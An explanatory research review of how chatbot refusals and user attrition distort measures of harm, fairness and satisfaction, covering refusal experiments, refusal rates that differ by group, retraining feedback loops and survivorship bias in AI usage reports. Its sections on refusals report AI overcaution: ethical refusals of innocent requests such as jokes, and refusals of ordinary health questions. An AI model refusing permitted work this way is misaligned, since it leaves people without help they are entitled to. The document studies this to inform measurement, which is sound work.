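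To connect refusals with attrition, a researcher would need to follow people for weeks or months. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot that comes closer to this. In that study, a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, and three or fewer failures preceded 90%. This suggests that people can give up on a service quickly. But many customers who stayed may also have had one failure, and bank customers can do their banking in other ways.

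The setting also limits the results. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-4.1-mini, is from April 2025. All the prompts are in English. Visitors to these free research sites included many enthusiasts and testers, who may find a refusal more interesting than a parent asking about a sick child would.

For a study of reputation, RAW's most important gap is that it begins when someone types a prompt, so it misses deterred users and questions people never ask. A chatbot's refusals could appear to do very little harm by this measure because everyone who minds them has already left.

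### Votes, ratings and interviews

Other studies of refusals measure different outcomes, so their numbers can't be compared directly with Kireyev's. Pasch examined 49,938 head-to-head comparisons from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, labelling 3,500 responses by hand and training a program to sort the rest. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

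A visitor who votes against a refusal already has another answer on the screen, so they lose nothing by rejecting the refusal. Someone in an ordinary chat has to rephrase the question, give up or open another app. This may be why the 28-point gap in Pasch's votes is larger than any of the clear effects in Kireyev's logs. Ties also matter, because 41% of ethical refusals ended in one, and both models must have refused in some of those cases.

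Many of these refusals were responses to fairly innocent requests, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Voters rarely preferred a refusal even on flagged prompts, where refusals won 11% of comparisons, compared with 7% on unflagged prompts.

Wording also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 US participants read a series of requests and imagined having an innocent or malicious motive for each. One request was for classic jokes, either to compile a light-hearted book or to find material that would offend people. Participants then read a prepared response and rated it on seven-point scales, including how willing they would be to use the chatbot again. The experiment produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

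Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least, with refusals that gave a reason or suggested a related topic in between. After full answers, they preferred what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information without usable details and never says that it is holding anything back. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Kireyev found a similar pattern in behaviour. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6, though the model may also have given the two kinds of refusal in response to different prompts.

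The imagined motive made little difference on its own, but participants playing a malicious user reacted worse to a refusal than those playing an innocent one. If real users did the same, refusals would drive away people with harmful aims first, and the rate of misuse among those who remained would fall. The determined users in the GPT-3.5 log, who were real users, suggest the opposite. Stated willingness to return is also a weak predictor of whether people return, especially when the request was someone else's idea.

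Participants in that experiment saw each type of refusal only once. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition by showing 599 people 18 responses each, with no refusals, a few or many. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, so its refusals didn't imply that the user had done something wrong. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusals also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. A chatbot known for frequent refusals may therefore gain little from wording each one more kindly.

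A refusal has more serious consequences when the user has come for help. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support.

After refusals from ChatGPT, one interviewee switched to Gemini. Another was angry at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend professional help, and wished they had listened sooner. A third accepted that the machine was trying to be safe but still felt that nobody could help. In a log, all three cases might look like a conversation that stopped. The first was a customer lost to a competitor and the second was arguably a success for the safeguard, but a single measure of re-engagement can't distinguish the three.

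A refusal can also change what people are willing to say. One interviewee told a chatbot that alcohol made them more tired as they got older, and it responded that it couldn't give medical advice. They felt it was no longer on their side and became unsure what would happen to the information they had shared. Someone who reacts this way may keep using the chatbot but never mention their health to it again.

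The interviews also give reason to doubt partial compliance. One regular user found vague, evasive responses harder to deal with than flat refusals, and called them "camouflage" because it took time to work out that the chatbot was declining. Someone who sees such a response once in an experiment may not notice the evasion. An operator that counts refusals by looking for phrases like "I can't help with that" will also miss these responses, and won't be able to explain why users leave after them.

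Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may have had unusually strong experiences. The study also recruited people who used chatbots for support, so anyone who gave up on them after one bad refusal was less likely to take part. The study shows several ways people respond to refusals, but it can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

### Refusals that fall more heavily on some groups

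If a model refuses some groups of users more often than others, refusals could change which users remain as well as how many. Several experiments have found uneven refusals, but the definition of a group varies among them.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) comes closest to a real user's experience. It tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 706 prompts that the model sometimes refused. The model refused the same prompts at significantly different rates depending on the race stated in the user's profile. Refusal rates fell sharply when only the user's dialect hinted at race. Choosing prompts that the model sometimes refused makes the differences easier to see, but also larger than they would be across everyday questions.

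Other studies asked models to play a member of the group. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 61.2% of those with less than a high-school education but only 4.2% of those with some college, while no other model refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found similarly large differences between models on harmless tasks. Some models never refused when told to act as a Black person, and others refused 40% of the time. A model that won't impersonate someone might still answer that person's questions, so these results are only indirect evidence about users.

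The group can also be the target of the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) inserted the names of 41 groups in turn into 800 requests for hostile content. The three models tested refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim people, and less often when it was Americans, the French or Taoists. Here a refusal protects the group, so groups with lower refusal rates receive less protection. These figures are little evidence of whether a Muslim user with an ordinary question would get an answer.

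None of these studies followed real users to see whether refusals drove them away, so we can only infer that some groups quit more than others. But small differences in refusal rates would add up. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who plan to have 50 conversations. The model refuses 2% of group A's conversations and 6% of group B's, and one refusal in ten makes a person quit for good. By the end, about 905 people from group A and 740 from group B remain. Group B has shrunk from half of the users to 45%, and the overall refusal rate has fallen from 4% to 3.8%, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. The one-in-ten figure is invented, since no study of refusals has yet measured the real one.

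A model that refuses every group at the same rate could also lose more users from some groups than from others. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed, who was managing a disability, found it upsetting when refusals came with advice to take a walk outside. Someone who can take a walk might find the same message merely unhelpful. But people with few alternatives may put up with more refusals before they leave.

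Tests for bias should reveal such differences, but many discard refusals before scoring because a refusal contains almost nothing to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show that this step can remove an entire difference in how often a model refuses questions about two groups. They asked three small open models about people described as American or North Korean, with various mental-health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or allocating housing assistance. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans in one set, and 58 of 60 and 33 of 60 in another.

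Putting the refusals back into the data didn't help. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven scoring tools, including lists of offensive words and language models acting as judges, and none identified the problem. A polite refusal contains no slurs, so most of the tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones scored it as clean. With one word list, answers about North Koreans originally scored 2.16 times as high for bias as answers about Americans. Adding the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, so the model appeared to treat North Koreans more fairly even though it refused to answer about them more often. Another list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained the word "can" and so matched every "I can't".

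A better judge wouldn't solve this, because each tool assesses one response at a time and the unfairness is a difference between two refusal rates. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score for completed answers. Counting refusals also takes care, because some of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't" that the original filter didn't recognise. Missing them would have cut the second set's ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

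The tests used only 60 prompts per nationality for each model and set, and all the refusals came from one model, so they don't show how common such gaps are. Reporting refusals by group is much easier in a test, where the researchers write the nationality into the prompt, than in a product. Chat logs don't usually record a user's race or education, so an operator would have to ask its remaining users or guess from how people write.

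## What happens when a system retrains on the people who stay

If refusals drive away more of one group than another, the mix of users changes even when the model stays the same. But developers keep training their models on data from current users. Once most of a group has left, the next version has fewer examples from that group to learn from, so it may serve the group worse and lose more of it.

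*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this loop mathematically. Its motivating example is speech recognition, where a program that often mishears a minority accent may drive away the speakers whose recordings would improve it. "Loss" in the title is a measure of how badly the system served someone, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, not the loss of users.

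### How a badly served group shrinks

In the model, the size of each group follows a simple rule:

next period's users = current users × retention rate + new arrivals

The retention rate is the share of people who stay, and it falls as the group's average error rises. The group stops changing size when it reaches arrivals ÷ (1 − retention rate), because arrivals then equal departures.

In an invented example, group A starts with 800 users, keeps 90% of them each month and gains 80 new ones, so it stays the same size. Group B starts with 200 users, keeps 70% each month and gains 20. It loses 60 users in the first month and eventually settles at 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each group's satisfaction rate equals its retention rate, so 90% of group A and 70% of group B are satisfied throughout.

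| Month | Group A | Group B | Group B's share | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 86.0% |
| 1 | 800 | 160 | 16.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 800 | 112 | 12.3% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 800 | 82 | 9.3% | 88.1% |
| 12 | 800 | 69 | 7.9% | 88.4% |
| Eventually | 800 | 67 | 7.7% | 88.5% |

Measured satisfaction rises by 2.5 percentage points, though the system serves nobody better than before. An operator that tracked each month's new arrivals separately would see their satisfaction stay at 86%, because a fifth of them still come from group B.

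Reputation would affect the rule mainly by changing the number of arrivals, which Hashimoto and colleagues held constant. If complaints from group B worsened the system's reputation within the group and halved the group's arrivals to 10 a month, the group would settle at 33 people, or 4% of users, and the operator's measured satisfaction would rise to 89.2%.

### What the autocomplete experiment measured

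To get retention rates from real people, Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocomplete systems on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The systems were simple and suggested the next word from the previous word. They were trained on tweets from a set of 366,361, which earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English by estimating the writers' demographics. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. For each mix, Hashimoto's team trained one system in the ordinary way and one with a method meant to protect badly served users, for a total of ten systems.

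The researchers assigned each worker ten tweets in one dialect to retype on an on-screen keyboard, with the system's suggestions available. They didn't recruit speakers of either dialect. Fifty workers tried each combination of system and dialect, for 1,000 responses in total. Afterwards, the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the share who said yes as the retention rate.

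Hashimoto and colleagues simulated everything after that. They estimated retention and satisfaction for mixes between the five they had tested, then applied the rule for group sizes over many rounds. With ordinary training, the minority group (African-American English) had a median satisfaction of 3.7 and a retention of 70%. The protective method raised these to 4.0 and 85%, and slightly lowered both figures for Standard American English. With the same arrivals, the minority group would eventually be twice as large if retention stayed at 85% rather than 70%.

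The experiment shows that the training mix and method affected how people responded to the system, but it doesn't show anyone leaving, because no worker had to decide whether to come back the next day. Saying yes to a survey question after copying someone else's tweets is a weak substitute for months of use. The satisfaction figure is even weaker evidence, because workers were rating how happy they were with the paid task as a whole. People who write in African-American English every day might have reacted differently from workers who were assigned it.

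### Why retraining can make the loss worse

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so each group influences the result in proportion to its share of the data. In the example with 1,000 users, group B's influence would fall from 20% to 7.7%. If one model can't suit both groups, the next version will suit group A better and group B worse. Group B's retention then falls below 70%, and its share shrinks further.

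Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a system that must give everyone the same number. Half of its users want −1 and half want 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. The best compromise is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Each person stays with probability e^(−loss), so about 37% of each group stays each round, and new arrivals keep the groups equal.

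If chance makes one group 1% larger than usual and the other 1% smaller, the best compromise moves by 0.01 towards the larger group. The larger group's loss falls to 0.98 and the other's rises to 1.02. Slightly more of the larger group then stays, and by the next round it is 1.1% above its usual size. The lead keeps growing until the system gives one group exactly what it wants. But if people reacted half as strongly to a change in error, the 1% lead would shrink to about 0.7% and then disappear. Whether retraining drives a group out therefore depends on both how strongly people react to errors and how much the groups' needs conflict.

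Retraining can drive a group away even when one rule could serve both groups well. In another simulation, a model started with similarly high accuracy for two groups of 1,000, and a single rule could classify both correctly. Random variation gave one group slightly less data, and retraining gradually changed the rule to suit the other. On most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell quickly after about 300 rounds. In the example that Hashimoto and colleagues plot, almost nobody from that group remained after 500 rounds.

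*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives conditions under which a change in the mix of users makes no difference. The average loss weights each input's loss by how common the input is. A sufficiently flexible model can make the best prediction for each input separately, so making an input rarer doesn't change its best prediction, as long as the input never disappears.

A large language model is much closer to this ideal than a program that predicts from one previous word. But Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, and a real model would learn less about group B from fewer examples. It also assumes that the right prediction for an input doesn't depend on who is asking. If a nurse and a worried teenager type the same question about an overdose and need different answers, the mix of users affects which answer the model learns to give.

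Companies do run such loops with chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot that its developers improved over many versions, partly using signals from its own users. The paper reports biases in those signals, but not any bias from users having left.

### Protecting the worst-served users

The protective method in the autocomplete experiment is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss for the actual mix of users. DRO minimises the highest average loss for any mix within a certain distance of the actual one.

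The operator first decides how small a group to protect. If that group makes up a share α of users, Hashimoto and colleagues set the distance to

(1/α − 1)²

on a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the chi-squared divergence. Any group with a share of at least α then counts as one of the mixes within that distance, so its average loss can't exceed the worst case that training minimises. Protecting group B at 20% of users requires a distance of 16. By the time it has fallen to 7.7%, or one user in 13, the distance has grown to 144, and the system must prepare for a much wider range of mixes.

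The method sets a threshold and ignores everyone whose loss is below it. Everyone else is weighted in proportion to how far their loss exceeds the threshold. Suppose 800 people have a loss of 1, 200 have a loss of 3, and the threshold is 0.9. Each person in the first group gets a weight of 0.1, and each in the second gets 2.1. The second group then has 84% of the influence on training, though it makes up 20% of the users. The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, which is useful for a chatbot whose logs don't record race or education.

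In the two-group simulation, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept accuracy at about 80%. Accuracy for the minority group was 75% even when that group made up only 1% of the data. The mathematical guarantee over time holds only if the worst-case loss stays low enough for retention and new arrivals to keep every group above the chosen minimum share. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify.

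DRO may make the system slightly worse for the majority, as it did in the autocomplete experiment. Because it treats high losses as a sign of neglected people, it also gives extra weight to mistakes in the data and to anyone who deliberately submits misleading examples. *DORO* (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The training loss fell steadily, but average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group both fluctuated. Removing the outliers made DRO stable, and adding new ones made it unstable again.

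Preparing for the worst case can also be too cautious. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes milder versions, such as minimising the average loss of the few worst-served groups instead of the loss of the single worst. The operator must still decide how much worse to make the service for most people in order to help a few.

Researchers have extended DRO to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. *TPO* (2026) allows for errors in the preferences and for changes in the mix of prompts and the weights of different groups. When preferences are more uncertain, the method trains the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one by a smaller margin. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey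 of such methods, warns that this caution can make the model less useful on average and that the preferences themselves may be systematically wrong.

Like inverse-probability weighting, these methods can't help a group that has disappeared from the data completely. An operator would have to apply DRO before the group left, or find data about it elsewhere.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, object that choosing the fairest model at each step can be short-sighted. A system that lost users from every group at the same rate would look equally fair to all the groups until every user had left. They instead plan several steps ahead, aiming to bring participation in every group close to 100%. In one illustration, this produced a rule slightly biased in favour of the minority, which kept that group in the data for later rounds. They tested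 the method only in simulations, where users always stay after a correct prediction and nearly always leave after a wrong one.

### When users can choose another provider

The discussion so far has assumed that someone who leaves gets no service, but a person who gives up on one chatbot can often try another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several providers at once. People shift towards whichever provider serves them best, and each provider adjusts its model to suit its current users. Both kinds of change reduce the total loss across all users. Except in fragile special cases, the market becomes stable only when each group uses a single provider.

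Dean and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with language models. If one model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each may receive more of the prompts it already handles well. Their mathematical model can treat tasks as groups, so one person could use both language models.

Total loss can fall while some groups become worse off. In an invented example, three equally large groups want explanations at difficulty levels 0, 1 and 2, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its preferred level. A single provider chooses level 1, so the losses are 1, 0 and 1. When a second provider enters, one can serve the first two groups at level 0.5 while the other serves the last group at level 2. The losses are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The total has fallen from 2 to 0.5, but the middle group is worse off and can't reduce its loss by switching providers.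 In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues also found that adding providers reduced the total loss but raised the loss for some groups.

Specialised providers also know little about everyone else, a problem that Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) call the overspecialization trap in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. In their model, each person has a favourite provider because of brand loyalty, familiarity or habit, and this preference stays the same however providers change their models. People choose their favourite some of the time and the most accurate provider otherwise. If at least half of choices go to favourites, there are markets in which a provider serves its own users perfectly but would serve the whole population arbitrarily badly, even though a model that serves everyone well exists.

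In these models, a user's fixed preference for one provider is the closest thing to a lasting reputation. It could explain how a company with excellent results among its own users might still do badly when a school or hospital gives its product to everyone. Dean and colleagues' reassuring result is about people who use the provider that suits them best, so it doesn't cover this case.

Narang and colleagues suggest that a provider could learn about people it never sees by collecting competitors' models' answers to those people's questions. In a test on census records from Alabama, where models predicted whether people had jobs, this raised one provider's accuracy for the whole population from about 60% to 78%. As few as 50 of these answers produced most of the gain. However, an algorithm had assigned each person a preferred provider by grouping similar records. The method also requires a representative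 sample of questions from the whole population, including people who have never used the product.

### Which groups survive

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses mathematics from the study of natural selection. A group grows if the model is more accurate for it than average, for instance because satisfied users invite friends. It shrinks if the model is less accurate for it than average, as people leave or persuade others to leave. If the model never changes, overall accuracy ends up at least as high as it started, only because the people it serves badly have left. Without the steady arrival of new users in Hashimoto's model, only the best-served group survives in the long run.

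Retraining doesn't fix this under ideal conditions, where the operator always deploys the most accurate possible model for its current users. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that every stable outcome then has just one group left. Several groups can coexist, but any small change upsets the balance. The system can end up with one group even when every group would be better off together. In one test, the groups were ordinary photographs and their mirror images. A model trained on both groups was 93.5% accurate, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on either alone, yet any imbalance between the groups tended to grow.

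Reweighting can reverse that tendency. If the operator wants a 50:50 mix and currently has 60:40, it trains as though the mix were 40:60. In the photograph simulation, this made the even mix stable.

Imperfect training can also keep groups together. In a test on handwritten digits, one group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones, and some of each group's most common digits were mislabeled. Each group therefore benefited from the other's cleaner examples, and the groups settled into a stable mix.

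In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, the system is equally accurate for all the groups that remain when the population stops changing. An auditor who compared only current users might conclude that the system was fair, when accuracy had become equal only because badly served groups had left.

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, found conditions under which a recommendation system keeps both people with mainstream tastes and people with niche tastes. The system guesses which group each visitor belongs to. A correct guess makes people in the visitor's group slightly more likely to return, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to. The system also learns faster than people change their habits.

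Under these assumptions, at least one group always stays. Both stay if the features that identify one taste are clear evidence against the other, because what the system learns about one group then helps it recognise the other. If the groups look more alike, the outcome depends on the share of mainstream users. In one simulation, where the critical share was 35%, the niche group left when half of the users were mainstream, but both groups stayed when a quarter were.

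The critical share can move as people come and go. In another simulation, half the users were mainstream and the critical share began at 53%, so both groups visited more often at first. The critical share then fell to 49%, and the niche group began to leave. An operator could see both groups grow and still lose one later.

Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service, counting people as having left after 30 days in a row without activity. Nearly half of the people who mostly chose less popular music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. Real departures are better evidence than a survey about future use. But people with niche tastes may be more likely to use several services, or may differ in other ways that affect whether they stay. A simulation based on the logs also predicted that the niche group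 would leave, but that doesn't establish that poor recommendations caused the departures.

### Assumptions about why people leave

In all of these models, people leave or visit less because the system served them badly, and in most of them, training also reduces the same errors that drive people away. A chatbot's refusals may not fit either assumption. An operator may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and count a refusal as a success when the user sees it as a failure. The next version could then become stricter even if the remaining users would prefer a more permissive one.

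People also leave for reasons mostly unrelated to errors. Someone may stop using a chatbot because their course has ended or their employer has chosen another product. Retention would then be a poor measure of satisfaction, because a group could shrink while receiving excellent service. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that groups with the same error rate have the same retention rate. But Chen and colleagues suggest that older users might give up after a few failures that younger ones would tolerate.

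None of this work measured how errors affect whether people keep using a chatbot. Kireyev measured drop-off within conversations, which can't serve as the retention rate in the equation. Without that rate, the theory can show how retraining might drive a group away, but not whether this has happened at any AI company or how quickly it would.

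## Which users are missing from ChatGPT and Claude usage reports

AI companies know when each person signed up and last used their product, so they could look for groups of users who have left. But the usage reports they publish mostly describe people who still use it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use by July 2025. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names also rose, from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Either shift could change a harm rate even if the model stayed the same.

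Chatterji and colleagues call their sample representative of ChatGPT conversations. It consisted of 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The sample therefore excluded people who asked questions without logging in, perhaps to keep the questions separate from their names.

### What OpenAI leaves out

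OpenAI has continued this work as Signals, a public dataset on ChatGPT use. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 but omits business plans and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The first version of Signals drew 100,000 messages from each month, and software labelled their topics without researchers reading them. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists further exclusions: users who opted out of having their messages used for training, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. Signals reports topics rather than harm, but a harm rate from the same sample would leave out the same users and conversations.

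Leaving out people who opted out of training respects a choice they made about their data, but it could make a harm estimate too high or too low. Some people may opt out because they discuss their health, and others because they handle a client's documents. In 2023, opting out took some persistence. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study, found that one method required people to give up their chat history, while the other was a form linked from a help article. The people who managed to opt out were probably more worried or better informed than most users.

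Some of OpenAI's safety research has the same gap. In one project, OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. The judges searched only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so they couldn't find failures that affected only users who opted out.

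Excluding minors protects children's privacy, and OpenAI (2026) lists this exclusion and the one for training opt-outs among its protections for users. But the sample therefore can't be used to estimate harm to teenagers. The filter relies on the age people give, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. It is also unclear whether people who give no age are excluded. OpenAI states in one description that the messages came from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which would exclude these people, but in another it mentions excluding only those who report being under 18.

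Privacy is also a good reason to leave out deleted conversations, since people who delete a conversation usually don't want the company to study it. But people are probably more likely to delete a conversation about suicidal thoughts than one about a recipe. If 1% of conversations involve harm, and people delete 30% of those and 5% of the rest, the harm rate among the remaining conversations is 0.74%, about a quarter too low.

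Deactivated accounts include those of people who left after a bad experience, and banned accounts include those of people OpenAI caught misusing ChatGPT. Privacy is a weaker reason for excluding banned accounts than deactivated ones, and excluding them could greatly lower the measured rate of misuse. Suppose 1,000 of a month's 1 million messages break the rules, and OpenAI later bans accounts that sent 600 of those messages and 1,400 harmless ones. Excluding those accounts lowers the measured misuse rate from 0.1% to about 0.04%. If OpenAI sampled the same month again after banning more offenders, the measured rate would fall further, although the actual misuse that month would be the same.

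Signals also samples differently from Chatterji and colleagues, who drew conversations at random and then picked a message from each. Signals draws messages directly, so each sampled message is 100 times as likely to come from a particular 100-message conversation as from a particular one-message conversation. Heavy users would dominate a harm rate calculated this way, so it wouldn't measure the share of people harmed.

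According to OpenAI's technical guide, the company weights the messages to give each day its correct share of the month's total, adjusting for changes in how it logs them. The weights don't make the remaining users represent the missing ones.

### Do people get better at using Claude?

Anthropic's March 2026 report compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Some of that gap came from what they asked Claude to do, since it was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

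Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. It also acknowledges that early users may have been different from later ones from the start, and that the comparison suffers from survivorship bias because Anthropic does "not observe people who signed up a year ago" and have since stopped using Claude.

Departures alone could produce such a gap. In an invented example, half of 100 newcomers succeed 90% of the time and the other half 60%. Six months later, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second remain, and each person succeeds as often as before.

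| | People who succeed 90% of the time | People who succeed 60% of the time | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50 | 50 | 75% |
| Still there after six months | 40 | 20 | 80% |
| Left | 10 | 30 | 67.5% |

A company that compared the 60 survivors with a new group of 100 similar newcomers would find a 5-point advantage for the experienced users, although nobody had improved. Comparing people within the same task wouldn't necessarily remove this gap. If everyone used the chatbot only for financial analysis, the gap would still be 5 points.

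A change in who signs up could also widen the gap. If only 40% of the latest newcomers were of the more successful type, their average would be 72%, and the survivors would appear to have gained 8 points. Attrition can also hide learning. If the most capable users moved to another product, the remaining users could improve and still have the same average as newcomers.

The measure of success is also uncertain because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users may write clearer requests, which make success easier both to achieve and to recognise. Claude could also count a wrong answer as a success if the user accepted it.

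Tracking the same users over time would show whether the success rate rose because users learned or because less successful users left. In the example, the 60 users who stayed had already succeeded 80% of the time in their first week. If they had learned, their own rate would have risen. A company that also kept the early results of the 40 who left could see that they had been less successful from the start.

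### Following the same people

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of them would be new users. They then sampled roughly equal numbers of people who had used it on one day, two days and so on, up to 50 or more, because a random sample would have contained very few frequent users.

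Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0% to 2%. The corresponding changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later used Copilot differently from those who joined earlier.

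The differences between frequent and occasional users were even larger, about ten times the changes within individuals. People who became frequent Copilot users were already writing more complex messages and completing more tasks in their early conversations. Researchers comparing experienced users with newcomers would have mistaken much of this difference for learning.

These results make selection a plausible explanation for much of Anthropic's gap, but they don't establish it. Copilot in 2024 was a different product, and six months may be too short for some kinds of learning. Individuals may also have changed in opposite directions, which averages wouldn't show.

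The measure of completion was also weak. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to label whether conversations were complete, and two people who checked a sample agreed on only 62% of it. In a separate check of public chats, many conversations that the model labelled incomplete had no clear task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi".

Even this study provides little information about the people who left soonest. Hicke and Tomlinson measured change by dividing each person's active days into quarters, so they could include only people who had used Copilot on at least four days. Someone who tried it once and gave up could appear in the comparison of frequent and occasional users, but not in the measurements of individual change. The data also ended on a fixed date, so some people may have kept using Copilot after their last recorded conversation.

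For its next report, Anthropic began sampling conversations every day instead of during a single week, and linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude. This was a step towards following individuals, although the linked conversations covered only mid-May to early June 2026. They can show how people with different habits answered the survey, but not whether the same people became more successful over several months.

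The linked sample also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, because a person's habits can't be measured reliably from a handful of conversations. This exclusion improves the measurement for regular users but removes people who had nearly stopped using the model. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

Researchers outside the companies can ask people to donate their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the histories of 300 people recruited through Prolific, so it could study how each person's use had changed. But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who tried ChatGPT and soon quit.

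### Signs of crisis among weekly users

Survivorship bias matters more when a report concerns people in danger. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed each of three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
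| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, the percentages corresponded to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people may appear in more than one category.

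These are estimates of distress among users, and they don't show how often ChatGPT caused or worsened it. They are also sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and over 40% of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods and users' behaviour change, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

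The denominator includes only users active in a given week, so it leaves out anyone who has stopped using ChatGPT. Someone who had a harmful conversation and then quit, went into hospital or died would count in the week of the conversation but not in later weeks. People who took a crisis to another chatbot because they expected ChatGPT to give them only a hotline number would never count as showing signs of distress.

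A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people show signs of suicidal planning in a year. At 1.2 million people a week, the annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. Finding the actual number would require following people from week to week.

The rate also depends on how many casual users are counted. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's heaviest users showed signs of emotional use more often than a comparison group. Some signs, such as using a pet name, were more than twice as common. Even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly wrote in English, most rarely showed these signs, and those who showed them regularly were concentrated in the top tenth.

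If ChatGPT then gained 200 million casual weekly users, and 0.05% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, the number of users showing such signs would rise from 1.2 million to 1.3 million, but the rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.13%. A company could report the lower rate as progress even though more people were in danger. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses a similar denominator, calculating usage shares among adults active in the previous seven days.

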